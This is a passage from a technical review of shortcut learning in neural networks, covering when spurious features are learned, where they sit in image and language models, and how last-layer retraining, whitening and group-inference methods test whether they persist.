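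Simple features had only a moderate tendency to appear first. The correlation between complexity and time of appearance was close to 0.5, so complexity accounted for about a quarter of the variation in timing. The residual connections in ResNets, which add a block's input to its output, carried simple features to the end of the network with little change, while complex features formed gradually over many blocks. Residual connections could help simple features persist, since later layers can pass them on without recomputing them.

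Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to the class scores. After the first epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By epoch 90, the important features were mostly simple. This fits better with the finding that easy features keep a large share of the representation, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network first relies on simple features and then moves on to complex ones.

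The most important 1% of features also became less complex during training, while the average complexity of all features rose and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features sinking to earlier layers as the network learns shorter ways to compute them.

That may be right, but they extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the curve doesn't follow individual features. The same decline would appear if complex features dropped out of the top 1% and simple ones took their place. They measured timing by looking for the finished network's features at earlier epochs, so this measure can't detect a feature that the network learned and later lost.

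These findings concern features in general, in one network. ImageNet has no labels for which features are spurious, and although grass and sky are plausible background cues, whiskers can be a cue too. The sedimentation result matters for prediction depth because, if core features also move to earlier layers, a peak in those layers late in training may not come from a spurious feature. This is less of a concern in the first two epochs, when Murali and colleagues saw their peaks.

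### Blocks trained on clean and skewed data

Qiu and colleagues found separate subnetworks for the core and spurious features in Boolean tasks. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov tested where shortcuts arise in image networks by training parts of a network on different data.

Each network was divided into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. Two copies trained side by side, one on clean images and one on skewed images, in which the spurious feature predicted the label. The copies shared some blocks, which learned from only one of the two kinds of data. The remaining blocks of the second copy had to adapt to the shared ones during training. This setup is closer to normal training than fitting new layers to a finished network.

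Their two main measures, as shares of the extra errors that the skew causes, are:

- encoding, the share that disappears when the first k blocks learn from clean data and the rest from skewed data;
- forgetting, the share that appears when the first k blocks learn from skewed data and the rest from clean data.

Each block's share is the difference between successive values of k. For each measure, the table shows the total share for the first three blocks, the next two, and the last layer of ResNet-18, with 127 of every 128 images skewed (p of about 0.99 or higher).

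| Dataset | Error, clean / skewed training | Encoding | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a digit as watermark | 4.3% / 25.3% | 39 / 61 / 0% | 3 / 21 / 76% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% / 18.2% | 37 / 63 / 0% | 2 / 31 / 67% |
| CelebA | 5.9% / 19.4% | 7 / 88 / 6% | 1 / 19 / 80% |

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, networks encode spurious features in earlier layers than those where they forget core ones. They summarise this as shallow layers mostly encoding spurious features and deep layers mostly forgetting core ones, but "shallow" overstates how early the encoding happens. Across three datasets and four architectures, the first three blocks account for more than half of the encoding in only two of the twelve combinations, both with a small vision transformer. On CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender, the fifth block contributes about 60% in every architecture. Networks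 encode a watermark, which is a simpler pattern, in earlier blocks. Dataset and architecture together explain most of the variation in where encoding happens (the paper gives two figures for this, 87.0% and 83.8%).

The term "forgetting" also needs careful interpretation. The last layer's 67% on Waterbirds means that training the final layer on clean data, while leaving the skewed blocks below it unchanged, would remove 67% of the extra errors and lower the error from 18.2% to about 7.4%. Most of the core information was therefore still in the activations, but the skewed final layer used it poorly. The remaining 33% is a better estimate of what the feature layers had failed to learn or keep.

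No single block was responsible for the shortcut. On CIFAR-10, one clean block in an otherwise skewed network removed up to 76% of the extra errors, whereas one skewed block in an otherwise clean network caused at most about 10% of them. This is consistent with a spurious signal that has to pass through a chain of layers, so that a break in the middle stops much of it. Both a separate subnetwork running through the whole depth of the network and neurons that carry both features would produce this result. Each block contains all the neurons at its depth, so the experiment locates the shortcut by layer but doesn't test whether it has its own neurons.

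### Neurons that carry both features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, gave each neuron in the last hidden layer a spurious score from 0 to 1. For each of 50 training images, they made a heatmap of the regions that drive the neuron and calculated the fraction of the highlighted area that lies on the spurious feature. The neuron's score is the average of these fractions.

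One dataset, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions. A coloured patch appears beside the lesion in 47% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. In a ResNet-18, neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded consistently to the patch and others to the lesion, while those with mid-range scores switched between the two from image to image.

Removing the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, from 37% to only 40%. When Le and colleagues also refitted the last layer on balanced groups, removing these neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 51% to 56%. The network's reliance on the patch evidently comes only partly from its most specialised neurons.

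A further test looked for a whole subnetwork. Le and colleagues froze the trained ResNet-18 and learned which connections to keep, using training data without the benign images that had patches. In the resulting network, the patch mattered much less. Accuracy on malignant lesions had been 57% without a patch and 37% with one, and it became 49% and 45%. The connections that responded to the patch were therefore separable to a fair degree. But the drop from 57% to 49% suggests that some of them had also helped to recognise malignant lesions. (Removing connections may cost some accuracy whatever they do, so not all of the drop need come from shared ones.)

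Vision transformers, which split an image into small squares and use attention to combine information across them, separated core and spurious features less cleanly. The average spurious score in the transformer ViT-B/16 was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 in ResNet-18. Le and colleagues found no clear set of neurons that responded only to the spurious feature. In the examples they examined, some attention heads, which move information between positions, linked squares on the lesion to squares on the coloured patch.

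The low scores are ambiguous. Le and colleagues attribute them to heatmaps being more spread out in transformers. On Waterbirds, however, the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird, so a spread-out heatmap should give a high score. The score is also zero when a neuron highlights nothing, which might account for part of the difference. The attention maps are more direct evidence of mixing, though they come from a few examples.

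The claim of two separate subnetworks is too strong for image networks. Convolutional networks have some neurons and connections that mostly serve the spurious feature, and many that serve both. The chance-level overlap in Qiu and colleagues' image counts is also consistent with this. Mixed neurons weaken the Boolean argument for persistence, which assumes that learning either feature doesn't change the weights used for the other.

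Neither of these studies shows when the mixing arose. Le and colleagues analysed finished networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov intervened throughout training but compared error rates at the end.

### Frequency, position and the correct answer in language models

Language models have an advantage for studying this question because some developers release checkpoints from throughout training. The evidence from these models so far seems limited, and most of it concerns heuristics that only partly fit the definition of a spurious feature.

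*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a broad version of the pattern, based on 1,314 checkpoints from three architectures. During training, all the models overfitted to n-grams of increasing length. An n-gram rule predicts the next word from the few words just before it, so the models moved from cruder rules to more detailed ones. This shows the order of the rules but not whether a short rule still affects the output after a longer one takes over.

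In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked specific heuristics by asking models questions such as which of two countries is larger. A model can answer correctly by comparing the areas. It can also name the country it has seen more often, or always name the one in a particular position. Frequency is a useful guide to size, since the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its number of mentions have a correlation of 0.62. Position does not predict the answer, because the test includes every pair in both orders.

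At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choice from the ratio of the two countries' mentions so far, the ratio of their true areas, and a constant for position. They then removed one term at a time and used the drop in the regression's accuracy to measure how much the model relied on that term.

The controlled runs used models with 163 million parameters, trained on ordinary text plus a varying amount of text that stated correct comparisons. Frequency mattered most around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000 at every mixture. What came next depended on the amount of comparison text:

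| Share of comparison text | After the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | A lasting position bias, and the model never learned the comparison |
| 0.1% | A shorter position phase, then the correct rule from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | The correct rule within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

The early heuristic also depended on the text itself. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared, the frequency phase nearly vanished and the correct rule emerged sooner. These runs are good evidence that the statistics of the data cause the phases. (Evening out the mentions also changes what the text is about, as they acknowledge.)

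The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained without added comparison text. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models kept the position bias and never learned the comparison. The 13-billion model reached the correct rule after about a trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. At the 32-billion model's first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions in which the smaller item was correct, where the more frequent answer is usually wrong. The early preference therefore can't have come from learning that frequency predicts the right answer, and it looks more like a general tendency to produce familiar names.

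Chan and colleagues conclude that training reduced the frequency heuristic but "never fully eliminated" it, even once a model had the correct rule. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequent one. This gap probably reflects a real remnant of the heuristic, but part of it could come from differences in area. Frequency and area are correlated, so pairs in which the larger country is also the more frequent one probably differ more in area, which makes them easier.

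Like any decision-based score, the regression behind the frequency curves can't show whether the frequency heuristic is fading or is being outweighed by a growing term for area. A regression on the difference between the two answers' output scores could distinguish these cases. In the 1% runs, the position bias never had a phase of its own, so there was nothing to fade. Where the correct rule did replace the position bias, the bias may have been outweighed without being erased.

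### Copying a name, then suppressing it

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) looked inside checkpoints of Pythia, another family of open models, to study an early tendency and the computation that later overrides it. Their test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with Mary, the name that appears once.

Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, well below chance, before rising to near its maximum, while loss on ordinary text kept falling. The dip recurred in nine other training runs with models of the same size, with an average low of 27.7%.

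Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced those heads' outputs with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the correct name's score rose relative to the wrong one's in all four models they tested. They confirmed that the heads copy by changing the name the heads read, which shifted the heads' contribution to the new name.

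Later in training, a head corrected this by lowering the repeated name's output score (its logit). The table compares the 160-million-parameter model at its low point and at the end of training. The "lead" is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's.

| Measurement | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct name | −0.75 | +3.79 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the second mention of the repeated name | 0.9% | 93.4% |
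| That head's direct contribution to the repeated name's logit | −0.03 | −6.22 |
| Change in the lead when noise replaces the activations at the first mention | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Change in the lead when noise replaces the activations at the second mention | +0.92 | −4.13 |

Transplanting the finished head's weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap to the final lead, and the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap in two larger models. The early error therefore came partly from a missing computation, and adding it helped without any change to the heads that copy.

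The row for the first mention is the most relevant to persistence. Disrupting the activations there helped the correct name by about two units both at the low point and at the end of training. So the first mention still seems to support the wrong name about as strongly at the end, but later computations seem to outweigh it. That would be the language-model counterpart of a spurious margin that stays the same size while the core margin grows. This isn't proof, because noise at one position disrupts everything the model stores there, and the net effect could be similar at both times for different reasons. Measuring the copying heads' own contribution at many checkpoints would test this more directly.

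Activations at the second mention, by contrast, hurt the correct answer early in training and later became essential to it. Information that first causes errors can become an input to the correct rule, in this case because the model has to notice that the name is repeated in order to suppress it. The network therefore keeps the early feature's information, but the effect of that information on the output reverses. The same reversal appeared in OLMo-1B, though Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that it works through the same heads.

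In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), copying also persists after a more general ability appears. The paper tested OLMo-2 checkpoints on prompts in which some labels appear twice and others once. The models could copy a repeated label from the first checkpoint, and this depended on sixteen identifiable heads. By 630 billion training tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model could also look up a label that appears only once, with 67% accuracy. It still gave the repeated label at every checkpoint when that was the relevant one. These numbers are rough because the paper used only thirty prompts of each kind. Copying doesn't seem to mislead the model on these prompts, so nothing in the task discourages it.

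Training on ordinary text probably reinforces the heuristic of repeating recent names and phrases, because those that have just appeared often appear again. It probably also reinforces a preference for familiar names to some extent. Training therefore continues to favour these heuristics in a language model, whereas it favours an image network's use of the background only as long as the background helps to predict the label. This makes the survival of these heuristics weaker evidence than the survival of background features that networks keep features they no longer need.

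## Retraining and debiasing methods as tests of what was kept

Methods for repairing a biased network can also be used to test which features it kept. If the network's decisions follow the spurious feature but its activations also carry the core feature, replacing the last layer alone should repair the decisions. If the repair fails, the activations probably lacked the core feature or carried it in a form that a linear classifier couldn't read. Other repair methods depend on when the network learned each feature, so their failures are better evidence about timing than about retention.

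### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Run the frozen layers on a smaller held-out dataset with equally many examples from each group, and record the final activations.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those activations.

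The data need to be held out because a network may have memorised its minority training examples. The activations for those examples would then indicate the right class even if the network had not learned the core feature.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the method as "deep feature reweighting" after observing that networks trained in the standard way learn features of both the background and the object. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then used the same refit to compare how much core information could be decoded from standard networks and from networks trained with specialised group-robustness methods, on both images and text. Qiu and colleagues take the two papers to show that standard training learns the harder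 core feature as long as the spurious correlation isn't perfect.

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) explain last-layer retraining with the hypothesis that a biased network has learned core features that hold for every group, but its last layer gives the spurious features too much weight. Le and colleagues point out in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that this argument assumes the network learned the features well and independently. That is doubtful for vision transformers, because many of their neurons seem to carry both features. Even in the ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues trained on skin lesions, worst-group accuracy was 51% after the last layer was refit on balanced groups.

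A successful refit on balanced data is direct evidence only about the core feature, because the refit would succeed just as easily if the network had erased the spurious feature from its activations. Testing for the spurious feature requires examining the weights the refit assigns or changing the data used for the refit.

### The weights on the spurious neurons

Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of their Boolean networks once on balanced data and once on the original biased data, then averaged the last-layer weights separately for the core neurons and the spurious neurons.

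| Last layer | Parity, core / spurious | Staircase, core / spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refit | 1.53 / 0.97 | 1.38 / 0.77 |
| Refitted on biased data | 0.57 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.01 |

The core weights fell by the same amount in both refits, so much of the overall shrinkage probably comes from the refitting procedure, which penalised large weights heavily. The balance of the data shows up in the spurious weights. After the balanced refit in the parity case, the core neurons had 57 times the average weight of the spurious neurons, up from 1.58 times before. (The figure of 57 isn't precise. A spurious weight that rounds to 0.01 could put the ratio anywhere between about 38 and 115.)

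Qiu and colleagues conclude that retraining works by lowering the output's reliance on the spurious subnetwork. The loss calculation predicts this too, because the best spurious margin is zero when p = 0.5. It also explains why the first small amount of balanced data brought the largest improvement in their hard staircase experiments. At a large core margin, the best spurious margin changes fastest with p when p is close to 1. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces it by 0.83, compared with only 0.20 when p falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

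The refit improved accuracy most when Qiu and colleagues applied it to networks from early in training. But a network can gain little from the refit late in training and still have kept most of the spurious feature, as the worked example with two-valued features suggests. While the spurious margin is larger than the core margin, a balanced refit raises minority accuracy from 0% to 100%, however small the core margin is. Once the core margin is larger, the refit changes no decisions, even though at p = 0.9 it still removes a spurious margin of at least 1.1.

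### Whether the spurious feature can come back

Last-layer retraining doesn't alter the frozen layers, so it can't remove anything from their activations. It reduces the spurious feature's influence on the output, but any later classifier trained on those activations can still use the feature. Refitting the last layer on balanced data and then on biased data produces the same classifier as refitting it on the biased data alone, provided each refit runs until it converges.

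The biased refit in the table is therefore a small test of whether the spurious feature can return. It gave the spurious neurons about 16 times the weight they had after the balanced refit in the parity case, and about eight times in the staircase case. The feature returned only partially. After the biased refit, the spurious weights were 28% as large as the core weights in the parity case, compared with 63% in the original network, and 47% as large in the staircase case, compared with 56%. The heavy penalty may have limited the spurious weights. These are also average weights, and a network with such weights might still classify every minority example correctly.

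*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments that measured accuracy. The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the original training and in the refit, using five ratios from 0.05 to 1 (majority shares from about 0.95 down to 0.5) and keeping the amount of data constant. The networks, all pretrained, were a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT for CivilComments and MultiNLI.

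Refitting the last layer substantially raised worst-group accuracy only when the refitting data were more balanced than the training data, and lowered it when they were less balanced. So a network that does fairly well on the minority group can lose that ability through a change to its last layer alone, as one would expect if the spurious feature had stayed available.

But a spurious feature that is available to a refit may not have been retained from biased training. Some of the networks in these experiments had trained on balanced groups, where the background did not predict the label, and a biased refit could still use the background. The feature probably came from pretraining. Hill and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy after a refit at a given ratio was close to that of a network trained at that ratio throughout, especially on CivilComments. If biased training had left a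 much stronger version of the spurious feature in the lower layers, the original training ratio would probably have mattered more.

The Boolean parity result doesn't have this problem, because a biased refit can find a four-bit parity only if the network learned it during training. For images, a proper test would train one copy of a pretrained network on biased data and another on balanced data, then give both the same biased refit. The difference between their spurious margins would measure what biased training had left behind. Hill and colleagues' experiments include such pairs of networks, but they reported accuracy rather than spurious margins, and they aimed to explain why retraining works.

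### When retraining helps

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that a refit could raise worst-group accuracy even when its data were as imbalanced as the training data, a surprising result they called a "free lunch". This result led to the question that Hill and colleagues set out to answer.

Hill and colleagues found evidence against their first hypothesis, which relied on neural collapse, where the activations for each class shrink towards the class average during training. The majority group would dominate that average and bias the last layer. Held-out examples don't collapse in this way, so refitting the layer on them might find a fairer boundary with wide margins. However, activations on the training data hadn't collapsed after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and the refitted layer was still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number.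 The smallest margin in each group was also a poor guide to that group's accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Their better-supported explanation is that the "free lunch" came from hidden improvements in balance. On Waterbirds, the earlier refit had used part of the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. On other datasets, the refit had balanced the classes, and a poorly chosen class-balancing method had hurt the network it started from. With no class balancing in either stage, refitting at the original group ratio either made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

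Reweighting the loss is another way to balance the groups. Automatic feature reweighting weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp̂), where p̂ is the probability that the original network gave the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.2 gets about 20 times the weight of one with p̂ = 0.95. A biased network tends to give minority examples a low p̂, so the weights partly rebalance the groups without group labels.

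This account seems to conflict with the biased refit of Qiu and colleagues, which improved robustness without rebalancing. The results probably differ because Qiu and colleagues used a heavy penalty, while Hill and colleagues used no explicit one. Even a weak penalty lowers the spurious margin that the loss favours.

The geometry of the activations matters as well. Lampinen and colleagues had found that features learned early tend to take up more of the variance, and that new classifiers rely on them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a refitted layer would behave this way. The widest-margin classifier minimises the total size of its weights, which they rewrite as

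Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

Here λₖ is the variance of the activations along direction k, and vₖ measures how much that direction contributes to the output. A direction with ten times the variance can make the same contribution with a tenth of the penalty. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the easy feature explained about ten times as much variance as the parity, so refitting a layer would strongly favor the easy feature.

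Whitening removes the incentive by rescaling the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The widest-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin, subject to every margin being at least 1. It therefore gives every training example a margin of exactly 1 whenever possible, which leaves no spurious margin. Puli and colleagues sought the same equal margins by changing the loss.

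Holstege and colleagues' theorem covers simulated data with more noise dimensions than training examples. For a majority share of 0.9 and the small feature noise used in their simulations, it gives a core margin of about 0.97 and a spurious margin of about 0.02, however large the spurious feature is in the input.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without any group labels. It also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On Waterbirds, whitening also improved the standard refit on balanced groups, so balancing the data hadn't fully removed the preference for high-variance directions.

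These gains are good evidence that the biased network's activations held core information that the ordinary last layer used poorly. Whitening only rescales and rotates the activations, so they still contain the spurious feature, and the improvement again reflects a change in how the last layer weights the features.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. They refitted a classifier on selected features from every layer and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Likewise, an earlier layer may still carry the spurious feature even if a probe can't find it in the final activations.

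Qiu and colleagues' harder datasets give a rough idea of how much of the damage a balanced refit can repair. In the hard staircase task, the refit raised accuracy on balanced data from 78% to 81%, closing about 30% of the gap to a network trained on balanced data throughout. On the hard Domino images, it raised accuracy from 69% to about 78%, closing 54% of the gap. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects core information that the lower layers never learned.

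### Finding the minority group early

A second family of methods is meant to remove the bias without group labels. Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly, uses the examples that network misclassifies as a stand-in for the minority group, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples. SPARE also infers the groups from a network early in training, but by clustering. Both methods need a point in training when the network relies on the spurious feature and has learned little of the core feature.

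LaBonte and Muthukumar note that theory hasn't yet justified this assumption or the one behind last-layer retraining, which is that the network learns both features. But their own theorem describes an ideal case for Just Train Twice, because the network's errors at the point where the analysis stops would identify the minority group almost perfectly.

To measure how well such methods find the minority group, Qiu and colleagues used the Jaccard score. If A is the set of examples that a method selects and B is the true minority group, the score is

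J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. The paper also reports a containment score, |A ∩ B| / |A|, which is the fraction of selected examples that belong to the minority group.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples at p = 0.9, so 100 belong to the minority group, and a method selects every example that the early network gets wrong.

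| Early network | Minority errors | Majority errors | Jaccard | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the spurious feature | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has partly learned both features | 60 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 450 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The second network classifies 95% of the majority group correctly, but its score is already below 0.5. The majority group is nine times as large as the minority group, so even a low error rate there adds many wrongly selected examples. At p = 0.9, a score of 0.5 requires a minority error rate of at least 50% plus 4.5 times the majority error rate. This is impossible if the majority error rate exceeds about 11%.

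Qiu and colleagues paused the first network after every epoch and inferred the groups each time. In the parity task, where reliance on the spurious feature spikes early, both Just Train Twice and SPARE identified the minority group. On the hard staircase and hard Domino datasets, both methods scored below 0.5 at every epoch, so stopping at a different epoch would not have made either one work.

Training a second network on the best of these inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the hard staircase and 53% on the hard Domino images, where random guessing would give 50%. In a wider comparison, debiasing methods produced networks that were about 35% to 64% accurate on balanced staircase data and about 39% to 58% on hard Domino. All of them did worse than the original network, presumably because the methods gave extra weight to the wrong examples.

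This happens because the network learns the two features at overlapping times. By the time it relies on the spurious feature, it also classifies some minority examples correctly using the core feature, and it still misclassifies some majority examples.

This failure doesn't show whether the network kept the spurious feature. Just Train Twice uses only the errors of an early checkpoint, so it would select the same examples whether the network later kept the feature or lost it completely. On the hard datasets, refitting the last layer on balanced data helped in both tasks where inferring the groups failed, so the core information was available even though the early errors didn't reveal which examples belonged to the minority group.

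LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar do not need a clean division because they select the examples with the highest loss or the greatest disagreement between two models. Qiu and colleagues found that minority examples tend to rank high on such lists. The user still has to decide how many examples to select. Qiu and colleagues used the true size of the minority group, which a user would not know in practice. Many of these methods also need a validation set with group labels to choose their settings.

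The methods do work on the standard benchmarks, where the spurious features are very easy to learn. Qiu and colleagues accept this for Waterbirds, coloured MNIST and the usual Domino images. These cases matter because a watermark, a chest drain or a patch of colour is far easier to learn than the property the network should use, and features like these probably cause many of the worst failures. But success on the benchmarks is a weaker reason to use the methods on data where nobody knows how hard the spurious feature is to learn.

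The methods also identified the minority groups poorly on the real datasets that Qiu and colleagues tested. They note that labels in datasets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments can be ambiguous even to human annotators. Ambiguous labels would cause errors in the majority group throughout training, and even a low error rate in that group is enough to make the Jaccard score very low.

### Learning the core feature first

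In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) use an analysis of early training to try to stop the network from learning the spurious feature first. Unlike Just Train Twice, their method needs group labels for the training data.

Their model is a two-layer convolutional network that cubes its neurons' inputs. Each example consists of separate patches in any order: one with the core feature at strength β_c, one with the spurious feature at strength β_s, and the rest noise. A neuron's alignment x with either feature grows at each step by approximately

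η · A · x²

where A depends on the feature's strength and the majority share. The network learns the spurious feature first if

β_s³(2p − 1) > β_c³

This resembles the condition for a network with a fixed kernel, except that the strengths are cubed. The spurious feature needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature at p = 0.95, but about 71% stronger at p = 0.6.

Growth in proportion to x² greatly amplifies an early lead. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature and p = 0.95, its growth coefficient is at least 7.2 times the core feature's. If both alignments start equal, the core alignment grows by no more than about 16% by the time the spurious alignment shoots up. Under the theorem, the network has learned the spurious feature by the end of this early phase, while its alignment with the core feature has barely changed. The theorem doesn't cover later training.

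Progressive data expansion begins with a small training set in which every group is as large as the smallest one. For Waterbirds, that would be 56 images from each of four groups, 224 in total. At p = 0.5, the gradient towards the spurious feature is zero in the model, so the network should learn only the core feature. The algorithm then adds small random batches of the remaining data and uses momentum to keep the weights moving in the direction they took during the balanced stage. Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8% in worst-group accuracy over the best previous method, with training up to ten times faster.

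The loss calculation suggests why the order could help. With p = 0.95 and no spurious margin yet, the gradient that would create one is about 75 times weaker at a core margin of 5 than at a core margin of zero. But the final target is the same in either order. Once all the data are in use, the loss is still lowest at a spurious margin of about 1.5, and a network trained for long enough would presumably reach it. The algorithm partly avoids this by returning the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

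Learning the hard feature first doesn't guarantee a representation free of the easy one. When Lampinen and colleagues introduced the easy output late, the easy feature soon accounted for more of the representation's variance than the parity did, although their networks had to report both. The small balanced set may also be a weakness. Progressive data expansion (PDE) did much worse on Waterbirds once the minority group had a different mix of bird species, and a network that learned its core feature from 56 waterbirds on land may have learned those species better than the category.
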